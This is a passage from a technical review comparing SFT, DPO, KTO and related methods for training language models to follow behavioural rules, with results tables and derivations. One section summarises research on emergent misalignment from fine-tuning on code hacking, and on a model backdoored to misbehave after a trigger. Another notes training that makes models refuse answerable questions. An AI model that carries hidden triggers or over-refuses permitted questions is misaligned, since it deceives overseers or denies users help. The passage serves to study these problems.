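| Delulu | 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| Python, single line | 3 billion | 52.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
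| Python, single line | 7 billion | 40.2 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 56.7 |
| Python, several lines | 3 billion | 27.1 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 9.3 |
| Python, several lines | 7 billion | 16.1 | 22.9 | 3.4 | 23.7 |
| Python, random span | 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 40.2 |
| Python, random span | 7 billion | 34.6 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 46.5 |

ORPO beat SFT on Delulu by 1.0 point at 3 billion parameters and 0.7 at 7 billion. With one training run each, these gaps are too small to show that the rejected lines helped. But the rejected lines did no obvious harm in ORPO, whose loss also trains directly on the chosen lines, so their presence alone can't explain why DPO collapsed.

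With DPO, the 3-billion-parameter model kept its score on single lines of Python and had the best result of the four on random spans. On completions of several lines, SFT and ORPO damaged it more than DPO did. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which were mostly one line long and apparently taught the smaller model to keep its answers short. But at 7 billion parameters, DPO destroyed most of the model's ability on all three Python tests.

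### Over-long output as an explanation

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the DPO collapse mainly to output that runs on past the end of the gap. To check for this, they cut each output to the number of lines in the correct answer and scored it again. They also measured edit similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for near misses. These are the Delulu results:

| Model | Exact match, full output | Exact match, cut | Similarity, full output | Similarity, cut |
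|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, untrained | 45.9 | 52.0 | 0.695 | 0.798 |
| 3 billion, SFT | 58.7 | 59.2 | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 0.288 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion, untrained | 42.9 | 48.8 | 0.628 | 0.770 |
| 7 billion, SFT | 61.7 | 61.8 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| 7 billion, DPO | 24.2 | 25.8 | 0.362 | 0.624 |

The DPO models wrote too much, since cutting their output made it more similar to the correct code. But cutting recovered only 3.6 of the 45.4 points that separated DPO from SFT at 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 of the 37.5 at 7 billion. Even after cutting, the DPO output was less similar to the correct code than the untrained model's output was, so much of the damage seems to be in the first lines.

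The test could still miss some over-long output. The training gaps start and end at the edges of a function call, which may be in the middle of a line, so a model could write the right code and then continue on the same line, where cutting whole lines wouldn't remove just the excess. On two of the Python tests, cutting lowered the 3-billion-parameter DPO model's score, possibly because some correct answers began with a blank line and the cut removed the code. Checking whether each output begins with the correct code would be a better test.

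Likelihood displacement could explain both the wrong code and the failure to stop. Most rejected lines differ from the chosen line by a single invented name, so the two share every other word and the end token, and DPO can make all of these less likely. Erfanian and colleagues don't report the log-probability of the chosen lines, which would test this explanation.

The training settings are another likely cause. The appendix lists one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and one batch size, 32, for all the training, but gives no beta. If DPO used those settings, its peak learning rate was 2.5 to 5 times the best rates Mahadik and colleagues found for Qwen3 models of similar size, and it made about 3,100 updates, compared with their 2,031. The median invented completion was also only 38 characters long, or perhaps ten tokens, and short answers need a higher beta or earlier stopping.

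Nobody seems to have tuned DPO, since the project's computing records list four completed DPO and ORPO runs, one for each method at each model size. They list 31 completed SFT runs, though many of these tested different training data with the same settings. The study is good evidence that SFT was enough for this rule, but weak evidence that a well-tuned DPO run would have collapsed.

### SFT also needed a lot of data

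The SFT result depended on having tens of thousands of rows. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Erfanian and colleagues got these exact-match scores on Delulu:

| SFT training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9 |
| 16,000 rows, Python only | 7.8 |
| 5,000 rows, random sample | 18.7 |
| 20,000 rows, random sample | 26.9 |
| 50,000 rows, random sample | 61.7 |
| 100,000 rows | 61.7 |

SFT on 20,000 rows or fewer made the model worse, and the Python-only run scored lower than either DPO model. Truncating the outputs barely changed the scores, so length alone doesn't explain the poor results. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem and scored 53.2 with 20,000 rows.

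The choice of rows also affected the score. In a separate experiment, Erfanian and colleagues asked three judge models whether each invented completion was correct, and measured its difficulty by the share that wrongly accepted it. With the same model and settings, three sets of 5,000 rows, from easy to hard, produced scores of 32.7, 37.4 and 37.7, compared with 18.7 for a random 5,000. Some of that gap may be chance, as each score comes from one run.

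Because the hard set outperformed the easy one, the paper claims that SFT can benefit from rejected responses indirectly, by using them to choose training examples. It also says that this kind of selection helps explain why SFT matched ORPO. But the main run didn't use the difficulty scores, so selection by difficulty can't explain that run's success.

### A sentence with two kinds of word

A rule can also require the model to produce a fixed form. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, tested a rule meant to reduce gender stereotypes in descriptions of people at work. Each sentence had to contain an "agentic" word such as "confident" and a "communal" word such as "caring", each from a list of ten. The prompt asked for a natural sentence beginning with, for example, "The nurse was", but didn't mention the rule, so the model had to learn it from training.

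Mahesh trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 15 occupations and held back five. SFT used 750 sentences that followed the rule. DPO used 750 pairs, in which the rejected sentence lacked one of the two kinds of word. Both ran for three epochs, or about 141 updates, with three random seeds.

The SFT model followed the rule in 99.87 per cent of sentences, compared with 4.51 per cent for the DPO model. Results varied little between seeds, with DPO scoring between 3.66 and 5.26 per cent, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the gap. SFT also worked on the unseen occupations. Only about 20 of its 15,000 sentences broke the rule. If each occupation had the same number of sentences, the five unseen ones had 3,750 in total, and about 99.5 per cent of those complied even if all 20 violations were among them.

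That test is still narrow, because every prompt used the same sentence frame. Mahesh didn't check whether the SFT model also inserted these words into answers on other subjects. The fluency scores showed no clear damage. Average perplexity under GPT-2 was 68 for SFT and 77 for DPO, with large differences between seeds for both.

About 18 per cent of the DPO model's sentences had only an agentic word, 11 per cent had only a communal one, and 66 per cent had neither. The study's example pair suggests why so many had neither. The chosen response begins "ambitious and caring" and the rejected one begins "ambitious and driven". Because both start with "ambitious and", DPO's gradients on those words cancel exactly, so nothing in this pair directly trains the model to start with a trait word. SFT trains every word of the chosen sentence, including "ambitious".

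The pair also doesn't show the most common failure. Most of the DPO model's sentences contained no trait words of any kind, but the pair's rejected sentence contains agentic words. If the other pairs were similar, the data never included a neutral sentence as a rejected response. The model could learn to tell the two responses apart and still write what it wrote before, much like the Qwen3 model that didn't talk like a pirate.

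Mahesh says the comparison used the same amount of data and computation, but the chosen responses may have differed. The SFT sentences came from 18 templates, and the printed DPO example doesn't clearly match them. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO, which also used a beta of 0.1. There is no sign of a hyperparameter search for either method. The DPO learning rate is fairly high for LoRA, so too little training isn't the obvious explanation, but a lower beta might have helped.

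The study also has no score for Llama 3.1 8B before training. GPT-4o and two larger Llama models never combined the two kinds of word when given the same prompt, so DPO may have raised compliance slightly from near zero.

### Whether preferences can teach "both"

Mahesh concludes that preference pairs can't teach a rule of the form "A and B", because they only indicate that one response is better than another. He extends this conclusion to RLHF, IPO and KTO without running any of them.

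The RLHF objective from which DPO comes can express such a rule easily. Suppose a sentence earns a reward of 1 if it contains both kinds of word and 0 otherwise. If the reference model keeps the rule with probability $p_0$, the best policy keeps it with probability

$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At a beta of 0.1, this raises compliance from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. The reward doesn't need a special case for sentences with both kinds of word, because giving one point for each kind would also rank those sentences highest.

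So the problem is more likely to be in the pairs than in preferences as such. A reward on every possible sentence would penalise neutral ones, but a DPO dataset only compares the sentences someone put in it. This affects the other methods differently:

- RLHF samples sentences from the model during training, so it would meet the neutral ones and give them a low reward.
- IPO would learn from the same incomplete pairs as DPO and has a finite target, so it could well fail here too.
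- KTO isn't a pairwise method at all.
- ORPO is pairwise, but it includes the SFT loss on the chosen sentences, so it would probably learn the rule much as SFT did.

A direct test would use neutral sentences sampled from the untrained model as the rejected responses. If DPO still failed after a search over beta, the case against it would be much stronger.

### Instructions that SFT never followed

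SFT doesn't always do better on rules with two parts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and KTO on Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some prompts required every sentence to end in a particular word and also either limited sentence length or banned a word.

They mainly studied misleading cues. They built some training sets in which a feature such as a date appeared in the correct answers without being the reason they were correct. In other sets, the correct answers covered only a narrow range. These patterns affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the data. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on some of the tasks.

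| Task | Share affected | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers only from 1 to 5 | 10% | 51.0 | 80.2 |
| Maths, correct answers only from 1 to 5 | 90% | 62.6 | 79.6 |
| Questions about a passage, chosen answer is "no answer" | 10% | 48.2 | 31.3 |
| Questions about a passage, chosen answer is "no answer" | 90% | 13.3 | 25.0 |
| Sentence limit and fixed ending | 10% | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Sentence limit and fixed ending | 90% | 0.0 | 8.3 |
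| Banned word and fixed ending | 10% | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Banned word and fixed ending | 90% | 0.0 | 8.3 |

On the two-part instructions, SFT scored zero for every model at both levels. DPO did slightly better in most cases, and reached 34.0 per cent with the 3-billion-parameter model on one version of the banned-word task. These results contradict any general claim that SFT teaches combined rules and DPO can't. But it is strange that all twelve SFT scores were exactly zero, especially as the training examples seem easy to imitate. The SFT models may have learned to produce something that the automatic checker always marked as wrong, such as an extra word or a different format.

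The "no answer" data is more relevant to behavioural constraints because it resembles a set of refusals. When the share of chosen responses that declined to answer rose from 10 to 90 per cent, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 35 points with SFT and 6 points with DPO. KTO accuracy also fell sharply, from 29.7 to 6.9 per cent. SFT and KTO presumably taught the model to decline questions it could have answered, which is the over-generalisation in the pharmacist example.

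Shuieh and colleagues take results like these as evidence that preference methods can be more robust to misleading cues in some tasks. A simpler explanation is that DPO hardly changed the model. The 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored between 79.2 and 80.2 per cent across four maths datasets and, with one exception, between 29.5 and 31.3 across eight datasets of questions about passages. Models that had learned much from such different data would probably have had more varied scores.

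The training settings support this. SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for three epochs, while DPO used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one epoch, in batches of 512. A few thousand pairs would give DPO fewer than ten updates, but Shuieh and colleagues don't give the number of pairs. They also don't report the models' scores before training, which would show whether DPO taught the maths or left the models' existing ability unchanged. They used one configuration for each method and report no hyperparameter search.

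### Steering a model away from bad answers

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a constraint needs rejected responses. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as hacking code, can make it give unethical answers on unrelated subjects. Kolář tried to prevent this while still training Qwen3-4B on the hacking task.

In this method, the model answers general questions, and a frozen copy judges whether each answer is ethical. The prompt for the judge is based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. When it finds a bad answer, the method generates an ethical alternative and adds the two as a preference pair. Training then minimises

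$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The SFT term here trains the model on the hacking task rather than the ethical answers, unlike the earlier remedy, which added an SFT term on the chosen responses.

A larger Qwen model scored answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. The average over five runs was 91 with the method and 85 with the hacking task alone. Accuracy on the hacking task was almost the same either way. The improvement in alignment is fairly small, and Kolář notes that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to some answers that were not misaligned by human standards. The scores also leave out answers that the judge found incoherent, so they can't rule out broken text.

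Kolář calls the negative examples critical, but the only evidence given is that attempts to steer the model "with SFT loss only" were unsuccessful. Kolář reports no scores, settings or number of attempts, so it isn't clear whether SFT had no effect, disrupted the hacking task or damaged the model. The weight on the SFT examples could matter a lot, because the ethical answers would be competing with a much stronger training signal to learn the hacks.

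Other methods also did fairly well in the same test. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activations, scored 90. Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that the bad behaviour appears to be requested, scored 88. DPO on rejected answers was therefore effective at preserving good behaviour in this test, but the results don't show that it was necessary.

Kolář's explanation is that misaligned behaviour takes up only a small part of the space of possible models and is easy to avoid once detected. This resembles the argument from the free-logit calculation that explicit contrast helps most when the bad answer is rare.

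Kolář also applied the method to a Llama 3 8B model trained to misbehave only after a trigger. The method corrected the behaviour when the trigger was active but not before, because until then the model's answers contained no misbehaviour to detect. A developer who wants on-policy rejected responses therefore has to find prompts that produce the bad behaviour.

### Chat quality

For general chat quality, SFT on chosen responses can be much worse than DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Both runs started from models already trained with SFT on a different set of conversations.

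The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The adjusted rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. The original SFT comparison seems to have swapped the model names above two columns, but the DPO scores show which model each column belongs to.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, adjusted | Llama 3 8B, raw | Mistral 7B, adjusted | Mistral 7B, raw |
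|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73 | 10.19 | 2.39 | 1.24 |
| SFT on chosen | 0.27 | 1.74 | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| SFT on chosen and rejected | 0.19 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 5.14 | 4.72 |

SFT on the chosen responses made Llama much worse but helped Mistral slightly. Adding the rejected responses as SFT targets changed the scores very little. SFT was probably learning the general style of the dataset, which both kinds of response share. DPO instead learned from the difference between them.

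The chosen responses in UltraFeedback are better than their rejected partners, but they may not be good answers by the standards of a newer model. Pang and colleagues similarly suggest that the data suits preference learning better than SFT. Weak chosen responses would also explain why protecting their likelihood didn't help. On the adjusted measure for Llama, DPO with an SFT term scored 4.25 and DPOP scored 4.53, both less than half of plain DPO's score.

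A small amount of SFT helped when it followed DPO. Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which runs DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality, then SFT on the chosen responses from the pairs closest in quality. Llama's adjusted win rate rose to 14.42 with 7,387 pairs in the SFT stage, but was only 6.48 with 18,653 pairs and 3.80 with 30,653. Moving more pairs to SFT removed the benefit, though it also left fewer pairs for DPO.

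The comparison may favour DPO. The DPO models came from an earlier project that released them with their settings, while the SFT runs followed a standard public recipe with no reported tuning. That recipe may have used a much higher learning rate than DPO, as the SFT stage for the starting Llama model did (2 × 10⁻⁵). A lower rate might have kept SFT from falling below the starting model. It seems less likely that SFT would have matched DPO, because it still wouldn't use the information about which response was better.

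### Results by type of rule

The results look less contradictory when the rules are sorted by what a good response has to do. The table's scores from Shuieh and colleagues cover all three model sizes.

| Type of rule | Comparison | SFT | DPO | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form, rule not in the prompt | Mahesh | 99.87% compliance | 4.51% compliance | One setting for each |
| Fixed form, rule in the prompt | Shuieh and colleagues | 0% accuracy | 0 to 34% accuracy | One setting for each |
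| Behaviour to avoid, one right answer | Erfanian and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 61.7% exact match | 24.2% exact match | Apparently SFT's settings for both |
| Behaviour to avoid, many acceptable answers | Kolář | "Not successful" | Score of 91, up from 85 | No SFT details |
| Graded quality | Pang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.27% adjusted win rate | 9.37% adjusted win rate | Released DPO model, standard SFT recipe |

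When a quality is a matter of degree, the chosen response is only the better of two, so most of the information is in the comparison. DPO has a clear advantage here, and Rafailov and colleagues found the same with summaries. SFT can still work, but it requires replacing the chosen responses with much better ones, so it no longer uses the same data.

When a constraint requires a fixed form, every chosen response demonstrates the whole rule. The model mainly has to learn to make a rare kind of response common, which SFT trains directly. DPO can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of the rejected response, and this may leave the required form too rare to appear. The trait-word result fits this explanation well. The zeros in the spurious-cue study don't, but they need to be explained before they can be treated as strong evidence against it. Both methods can also fail when the output is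 long, as with the spreadsheet model that kept dropping rows.

Rules about what to avoid are harder to classify because some allow only one right answer and others allow many. With "do not invent a method name", each gap in the code has one recorded answer, so SFT can replace the bad completion with the right one. A rule such as "do not give unethical advice" allows countless good answers, and a set of examples covers only a few of them. SFT then lowers the probability of bad answers only as far as its examples compete with them.

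Rejected responses should be most useful in that last case, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Settling the question would take an experiment like Kolář's with two more runs: a properly tuned SFT run on the same ethical answers, and a run that uses ORPO or a summed SFT term to keep those answers likely. The experiment would also need to include ordinary questions close to the forbidden subject, to catch over-generalisation.

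## Training with one side of the pair, or with no pairs

Replacing DPO with SFT removes the rejected responses, but it usually also changes the learning rate and the weight on each example. A cleaner test is to turn off the DPO gradient from either the chosen or the rejected response for part of a run and leave the other settings unchanged.

### Switching off half of the gradient

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, did this with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with SFT and then with two epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback. To choose when to switch off each half, they measured whether it was moving the model towards the answers that the finished model would give:

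$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{half}}$ is either the chosen or the rejected half of the DPO loss. If $\delta$ is positive, a small step on that half makes the final answers more likely.

On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the rejected half moved it away. These effects later reversed, between updates 120 and 150 for Qwen. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the chosen half accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers throughout training.

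Wang and colleagues then removed each half while that half was moving the model away from its final answers. One Qwen run used only the chosen half for the first 120 updates. Another started from an ordinary DPO checkpoint at update 180 and continued with only the rejected half. Both changes lowered the win rate against the SFT model, as did the equivalent changes to Pythia. This suggests that each half usefully restrains the other.

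The chosen-only run removed the push against rejected responses, but it wasn't quite SFT, because the weight on each example, $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, still depended on the rejected response.

Another result from Wang and colleagues seems to conflict with this one. Their modified method, controlled DPO, gradually replaces the chosen half with the rejected half:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rejected}}$$

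where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1. In the schedule selected for Qwen, training used only the chosen half until update 100 and only the rejected half after update 200, out of about 240. These are almost the same deletions that had lowered the win rate, yet the controlled method beat DPO. Alternative schedules for Qwen won between 83.6 and 87.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 72.1 per cent for DPO.

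The factor of 2 is unlikely to explain the difference, because Adam largely cancels changes in gradient size. The order may matter more, since the rejected-only phase now follows a chosen-only one. The researchers also selected checkpoints on validation data, so the selected model may have had little rejected-only training. The results suggest that both halves help but don't have to be used at the same time.

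### Rejected responses from the current model

There is one setting in which the rejected half should contribute very little. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyse a form of online DPO with fixed chosen responses, where each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current model. (This is a different group from Pang and colleagues, who proposed MixDPO.)

While the margin is small, the weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is close to one half for every pair. The average push against the rejected responses is then proportional to

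$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

It vanishes because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one. What remains is the push towards the chosen responses. The next term in the approximation adds a penalty for drift:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big]$$

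The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws for each prompt, that the rejected ones always come from the current model, and that beta is small. The approximation also needs small margins, because it replaces $\sigma(-m)$ with $1/2 - m/4$. This is accurate at a margin of 0.4, but at a margin of 2 it gives a weight of 0 instead of 0.12.

For a behavioural constraint, it matters that this setup labels every sample as rejected, even if it keeps the rule. Suppose a checker kept only the samples that break the rule, and let $p$ be the model's probability of breaking it. The average would then be

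$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ breaks the rule}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

This doesn't vanish, and training against these samples lowers the total probability of breaking the rule, however the violation is worded. So the theorem isn't evidence that filtered rejected responses are useless. But they become harder to find as the model improves, because when $p$ is 0.001, it takes about a thousand samples to find one violation.

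Pan and colleagues tested their prediction on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model based on Llama 3.1. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the best became the chosen response. The table also includes ordinary DPO, which used the worst of the five as the rejected response. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
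|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT on chosen | 18.7 | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 71.8 | 47.5 |
| Open Assistant 2, ordinary DPO | 20.9 | 72.3 | 48.4 |
| UltraFeedback, SFT on chosen | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |

Online DPO and SFT scored within two points of each other on every test, as the theorem predicts. But on UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO beat SFT by 3.3 points on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, so deliberately poor rejected responses may have helped.

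SFT did much better here than in the MixDPO study, where it lowered Llama 3 8B's chat score. The starting models differed, and the chosen responses here were the best of five, which made them better targets.

### Learning from two weak answers

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

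$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They argue that it is unreasonable to expect the trained model to be much better than its chosen responses, but the formula allows this. Suppose a model keeps a rule half the time, while the chosen responses keep it 30 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 10 per cent. With a beta of 1, the formula multiplies the probability of keeping the rule by 3 and that of breaking it by 0.78. After rescaling, the model keeps the rule 79 per cent of the time. SFT on the same chosen responses would pull it down towards 30 per cent.

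This is the idea behind delta learning, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed UltraFeedback responses written by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. In another experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

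| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak over weaker | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak over weaker | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own over 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains are small, but SFT on the same chosen responses made all three models worse. Reversing the pairs in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain didn't come from DPO training in general.

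Geng and colleagues got larger gains with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The chosen responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that scored 45.8, and the rejected ones came from a 0.5-billion-parameter version that scored 34.3. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 59.3. Pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions raised it to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge.

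The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Tülu scored 31.2, so Tülu may have learned some mathematics by imitation. GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, gives a cleaner example of a model improving by training on a weaker model's answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.2 and Tülu scored 76.0, yet training on Qwen's answers raised Tülu to 79.8.

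Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier in which each model is a vector, and a smaller angle to the correct vector means higher accuracy. The better teacher's vector is at a smaller angle than the worse teacher's, so the difference between the two vectors has a component in the correct direction even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. The teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's when there are many dimensions, and they do little harm if training stops in time.

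The case for chosen/rejected pairs is strongest when nobody can supply a good target answer. Given two poor answers, SFT can only imitate the better one, whereas DPO can learn from the difference between them.

The difference between the chosen and rejected responses indicates which way to change the model's behaviour, but not how far. Geng and colleagues tested this in a simple case by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with different numbers of bold section headings.

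| Training | Average headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

A model trained to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. This met the goal of more headings to an extreme degree, but it was a collapse in format if the goal was three. SFT on three headings came much closer to three, though SFT isn't exact either, since SFT on nine headings produced almost 25.

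A large difference between the responses doesn't guarantee an improvement. When the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions, DPO made Tülu worse, and the probability of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was lowering the probability of answers that were much better than Tülu's own.

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu checkpoint but concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from the second-worst tier to the best, with the worst response always rejected, raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses helped mainly until they were as good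 as the model's own. The studies used different data and measures, but both suggest using good chosen responses when they exist, so delta learning matters most when there are none.

### Labels without pairs

A developer may have a collection of answers that a checker has passed or failed, with only one answer to each prompt. KTO can use these labels directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss for one response is

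$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

As in DPO, $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The baseline $z_0$ replaces the other response in the pair. It is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The trainer computes it by matching responses in a batch with the wrong prompts, averaging their log-probability differences, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad responses count.

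In the pharmacist example, the referral and the dose have separate labels. Beta is 0.1, both weights are 1 and $z_0$ is zero.

| Change, referral | Change, dose | Loss, referral | Loss, dose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| −3 | −6 | 0.574 | 0.354 | 0.464 |

The starting loss of 0.5 can be used as a check, like DPO's 0.693. In the last row, the good answer has lost probability, which raises its loss, but the bad answer's loss has fallen enough to offset this. The average loss is almost the same as when the good answer gains probability. The sigmoid curve is almost straight near zero, so the average depends mainly on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability, as it does in DPO. Dropping the pairs therefore doesn't by itself prevent likelihood displacement.

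KTO behaves differently once the changes are large, because it weights each response in proportion to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the number inside the sigmoid. This weight shrinks when a response has moved far in either the right or the wrong direction. With $z_0$ still at zero, a good answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 nats has a factor of 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the start. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the model from learning correct examples that are hard.

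The baseline $z_0$ also protects less against over-generalisation than it seems to. If the model makes referrals 5 nats more likely on every prompt and $z_0$ rises to 5, the loss on a referral returns to 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes an answer desirable. But the trainer treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so nothing directly discourages referrals from spreading. The developer still needs ordinary questions in the data and the evaluation.

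KTO does not need pairs, but it normally still trains on bad responses. To test whether pairing matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mirstral-7B with KTO on only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the training data by 72 per cent. When GPT-4 compared this model's responses with those that SFT would have used as targets, the model won 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for KTO on all the data and 60.0 per cent for DPO. The 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap, so KTO may not be better than DPO, but removing the pairs did little harm.

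They also discarded up to 90 per cent of the good examples when training Llama-7B, increasing $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO. In general, they advise keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 100 referrals and 1,000 doses, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15 if $\lambda_U$ is 1.

KTO's advantage is less clear in smaller models. On Pythia models from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, it did not differ significantly from DPO. A more recent comparison by Shuieh and colleagues found KTO less robust than DPO when most of the training answers were refusals. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise or contradiction, as they should when a program checks a clear rule. In that case, KTO's main advantage is that unpaired labels are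 easier to collect.

The learning rate needs to change as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO on 8-billion-parameter models, ten times their default for DPO. Switching a failed DPO run to KTO with the same settings may therefore look safe only because the model is learning slowly.

### Training only on what to avoid

The simplest way to train on bad answers alone is to reverse SFT by minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This loss has no lower bound, and the weight on an example stays the same even after the model has effectively stopped producing it.

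Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this quickly destroys a model's general ability and leaves it producing gibberish. (They are not connected with Zhang's Constitutional AI experiments.) Their task was unlearning, in which a model has to forget part of its training data. They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is DPO without the chosen response:

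$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta_\theta(y)\big)$$

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and the weight on each example is $2\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta(y))$. At a beta of 0.1, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.24 after the response's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, and 0.01 after it has fallen by 50. As beta approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every response and NPO becomes the same as reversed SFT.

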